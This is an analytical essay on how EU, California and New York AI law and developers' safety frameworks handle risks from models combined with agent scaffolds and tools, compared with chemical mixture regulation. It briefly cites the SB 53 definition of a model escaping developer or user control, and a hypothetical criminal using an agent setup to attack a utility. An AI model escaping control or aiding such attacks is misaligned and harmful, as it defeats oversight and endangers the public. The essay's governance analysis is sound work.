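The rules in force in December 2026 put nearly all the duties about catastrophic risk on the firm that trained the model. This is partly because model developers wrote the safety frameworks that, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

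### Europe: models and the systems built on them

The EU's AI Act, like Bengio and colleagues, distinguishes models from systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to evaluate them, reduce any "systemic risk" and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that build systems on these models have separate duties, which depend mostly on what the system is for. These are strict for uses such as hiring and light for most others.

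The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

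The Code's safety chapter applies to models and not to the systems that others build on them. But when developers assess a model, they have to consider the software that people can reasonably be expected to put around it, and the computing power available when it runs. This affects three stages of the work:

- In testing, developers should match the scaffolds and tools that attackers could realistically use, as well as those in planned products. They should also match the ways people already use similar models, if they know about them and can't rule out the same use of their own.
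- After release, they should watch how people use the model, for instance through user feedback, incident reports and public forums.
- They should update their risk report if they have good reason to think its conclusion no longer holds. New tools, more computing power in use, or a change in the systems that contain the model could all be reasons.

This law comes closer than any other discussed here to requiring tests of combinations. It is limited by what the developer knows and can foresee. A developer can't be expected to test a scaffold that a criminal has kept secret. But a developer also has less to test if it knows little about its customers' products, and only the monitoring duty discourages it from staying ignorant.

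OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both the Code and California's law, leaves some room for a narrow reading. As one example of a reason to update a report, it lists integrations "into OpenAI's systems" that have materially increased risk. It doesn't mention integrations into another company's agent, although the general rule would cover them. OpenAI also promises to consider an update every six months for its most capable models, but it won't consider one necessary if "the model's capabilities have not materially changed". A better outside scaffold doesn't change the model itself, so whether it counts depends on whether a model's capabilities include what it can do with a scaffold.

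### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that set rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it.

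The law is about "catastrophic risk", which has a long definition. In the text reproduced by AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), an archive of AI legislation, it means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or its use or release, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

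- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software", but only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". So a developer can't escape the law just by pointing out that someone else supplied the scaffold. The exclusion mostly repeats a condition in the main definition.

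SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute", and combined systems make the phrase hard to apply. An agent that breaks into networks would never succeed without a model, which suggests the model's contribution was material. But if the agent does almost as well with a free model that anyone can download, the developer could argue that its own model added very little. The law doesn't specify which comparison matters. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update certain definitions, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk".

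The clause on cyberattacks applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who steers an agent through a break-in arguably provides that oversight, so the attack may fall outside the definition however much damage it does. The weapons clause has no such condition, so it can cover a person and a model working together.

SB 53 also lets large developers choose how to test. They have to publish their approach, summarize their results, and publish a new report when they release a new or "substantially modified" model, but each developer decides what counts as substantial. The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "combination with other software", so legislators clearly had combinations in mind, but combining the model with that software doesn't require anyone to do a new assessment. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*,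 notes that California doesn't require outside audits either, though in September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent checks.

Earlier proposals went further. A California bill, apparently SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, counted giving a model tools or combining it with other software as a "post-training modification", according to a State Assembly analysis. The National Law Review reports that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have made developers describe how they test for "combination with other software" and for use with more computing power.

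New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, it has the same exclusion for harm in combination with software. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that New York and California now require identical safety frameworks. California's list of what a framework must contain doesn't include combinations, so New York's explicit testing requirement seems to have disappeared.

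### What the companies promise

The leading developers also have their own frameworks, which differ in how they treat combinations:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| What the company assesses | Models | Models and major agentic systems | Models, with scaffolds added for testing |
| How it allows for later enhancements | Through regular reports | By treating each result as a lower bound and watching for new techniques | Through a safety buffer below the danger level |
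| What leads to a new assessment | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable model | A new leading model, a major new agent, or a significant change in how people can use an existing model | A new model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit of the three. The company promises to test with "the best presently-available scaffolds" and to adjust its tests to the access people will have, for example by retraining a model if it plans to release the weights. One of the framework's highest danger levels, the one for cybersecurity, describes a "tool-augmented model". In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached this level because of what it can do "with the right tools and access". The framework may change soon, since OpenAI was already rewriting it in August, according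 to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its danger levels in terms of "AI systems", but its regular Risk Reports cover models. From October 2024, an earlier version committed Anthropic to a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months of accumulated enhancements. The current policy has no such trigger, and none for a new outside tool or scaffold. This may make little difference in practice, because Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and can include new scaffolds in its evidence. But if a dangerous scaffold appears just after one report, the next could be six months away.

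The first version of Anthropic's policy also required a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic replaced it in 2024 with informal estimates of future improvements, saying the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure. That's a fair description of the science, but the change removed a number that outsiders could have held the company to.

The law doesn't necessarily enforce a company's strongest promises about scaffolds. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under it. For OpenAI that is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which treats test results as a lower bound but doesn't repeat the promise to use the best available scaffolds. Anthropic also has a separate document for its SB 53 duties. SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the voluntary promises still have some legal weight.

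### A model, an agent and a scanner

Suppose a large American company trains a model and sells access to it in California and Europe. A startup sells agent software that gives the model a memory and a work plan. A third firm sells a scanner that finds weaknesses in computer networks. A hospital connects all three to test its defenses, and later a criminal copies the setup to attack an electricity company.

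In Europe, the model's developer has to consider this combination if it could reasonably have foreseen it, and has to give the startup the technical information it needs to build on the model. The startup is the provider of a system, so most of its duties depend on whether the system counts as high-risk. It probably doesn't, because the AI Act's preamble says that components used only for cybersecurity aren't safety components of critical infrastructure. The startup could take on a model developer's duties by retraining the model heavily, but the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used in the original training, and writing a scaffold uses no training compute.

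If the scanner isn't AI, its maker has duties under the Act only when the scanner goes into a high-risk system. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which take effect on a separate schedule, would then require a written agreement about sharing information.

California's SB 53 requires the developer to assess catastrophic risk using its own published method. If the attack met the whole definition, the developer would have to report it within 15 days of discovering it. The startup, the scanner's maker and the hospital have no duties under SB 53, though they might still face ordinary lawsuits.

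| | Model developer | Agent startup | Scanner's maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess foreseeable combinations, monitor use and report serious incidents | Mostly duties that depend on the system's purpose | Usually none | Few, unless the system is high-risk |
| California | Assess catastrophic risk by its own method and report critical incidents | None | None | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | None | None | None |
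| Company frameworks | Whatever the developer has promised | None | None | None |

So everybody could follow the rules without anybody testing the combination before the criminal used it. The developer might never have heard of the scanner. The startup knows how its agent behaves with the model, but it has no duty to look for catastrophic risks and may not know how. The hospital only wanted to check its own network.

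Changing the model can remove even the developer's duties. If the startup switches to a downloadable model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that model is above Europe's threshold but below California's, and SB 53 no longer applies to anyone in the example. A good scaffold might make up for the weaker model, but the scaffold doesn't count toward the threshold.

The startup could also divide the work among three models from three companies. Each company would assess its own model, and each might argue that its contribution to a later attack wasn't material. Responsibility would be even harder to assign for a loose network of agents, the kind that might become a patchwork AGI, because there might be no company that chose the combination.

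### The case for making the deployer responsible

One remedy would be to give more duties to the deployer, the person or organization that puts the system into use. A hospital that deploys an agent, for example, knows which computers the agent can reach, who is watching it and how to switch it off. The model's developer doesn't know these things and can't test every setup its customers might create. Similarly, the engineers who design a bridge are responsible for whether it stands up, even though the steelmaker tests the steel.

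This division would also protect people who make ordinary tools. If the developer of a free network scanner had to assess everything an AI agent might do with it, many developers would stop publishing scanners, and defenders would lose tools they need. The division fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model's safety depends on where and how people use it.

But some deployers are criminals, who will not file risk assessments. Deployers also have less reason to be careful when the harm would fall on strangers. And many of them would repeat the same expensive tests. At the earlier example's price of $55,000 to test a system with ten add-ons, 10,000 customers would spend $550 million in total. The developer could instead test the most common arrangements once and share the results.

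The case for the deployer is therefore strongest for risks that depend on local details, such as an agent with access to a hospital's medicine pumps, and much weaker for abilities the model has in every deployment. Someone with access to the model needs to test those abilities, and the startup is well placed to tell the developer which combinations its customers use.

### What chemical regulators do about mixtures

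Chemical regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. They usually set a safe level for one substance at a time, but people are exposed to many at once.

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp tested what this can miss in *Something from "Nothing"* (2002). They took eight substances that weakly imitate the hormone estrogen, including bisphenol A, used in plastics, and genistein, found in soybeans. They tested these on yeast cells modified to carry a human estrogen receptor and change color when a substance activates it. They first measured the effect of each substance alone and found the highest concentration at which it had no detectable effect. Then they mixed all eight, each below that concentration, in proportions that kept any one from dominating. The mixture had a substantial effect.

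This can happen even if the chemicals don't make each other stronger. If the effect grows with the square of the dose, and a full dose produces an effect of 100%, then a tenth of a dose produces 1%. Adding the separate effects of eight substances, each at a tenth of a dose, would predict 8%. But if they all act on the same receptor, their doses add up to eight tenths of a full dose, and the effect is 64%. Silva and colleagues found that adding doses this way, after adjusting for each substance's strength, predicted their results very well, while adding the separate effects gave predictions that were much too low.

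Regulators use a similar idea in the hazard index, which the US Environmental Protection Agency has used since the 1980s. They divide each exposure by its safe level and add up the results:

hazard index = (exposure 1 ÷ safe level 1) + (exposure 2 ÷ safe level 2) + …

If three chemicals that harm the liver are present at 50%, 40% and 30% of their safe levels, the index is 1.2. Each would pass by itself, but an index above 1 means regulators should look more closely at the mixture.

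AI evaluators can't simply copy the hazard index. The made-up agent from earlier scored 10 by itself, gained 5 points from a scanner and gained 2 from a memory. If a score of 50 would be dangerous, the index would be 10/50 + 5/50 + 2/50, or 0.34, which looks very safe, but the combined system scored 60. The index works for chemicals that do the same thing because their doses add up, whereas a scanner and a memory do different things and make each other more useful. Many tools also have no meaningful "safe level". For example, a notepad isn't dangerous in any quantity, but an agent may need one to finish an attack.

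People also choose AI combinations on purpose, unlike the mix of chemicals in a river. An attacker can try hundreds of scaffolds and keep the one that does the most harm.

The river is a closer comparison for responsibility. If 20 factories each release a legal amount of waste, no single factory made the mixture downstream, so public agencies test the river itself. A public body such as AISI could regularly test the most popular combinations of models, agents and tools in the same way, whoever built them. It would miss private combinations, because they run on a company's own computers, which outsiders can't sample as they can a river.
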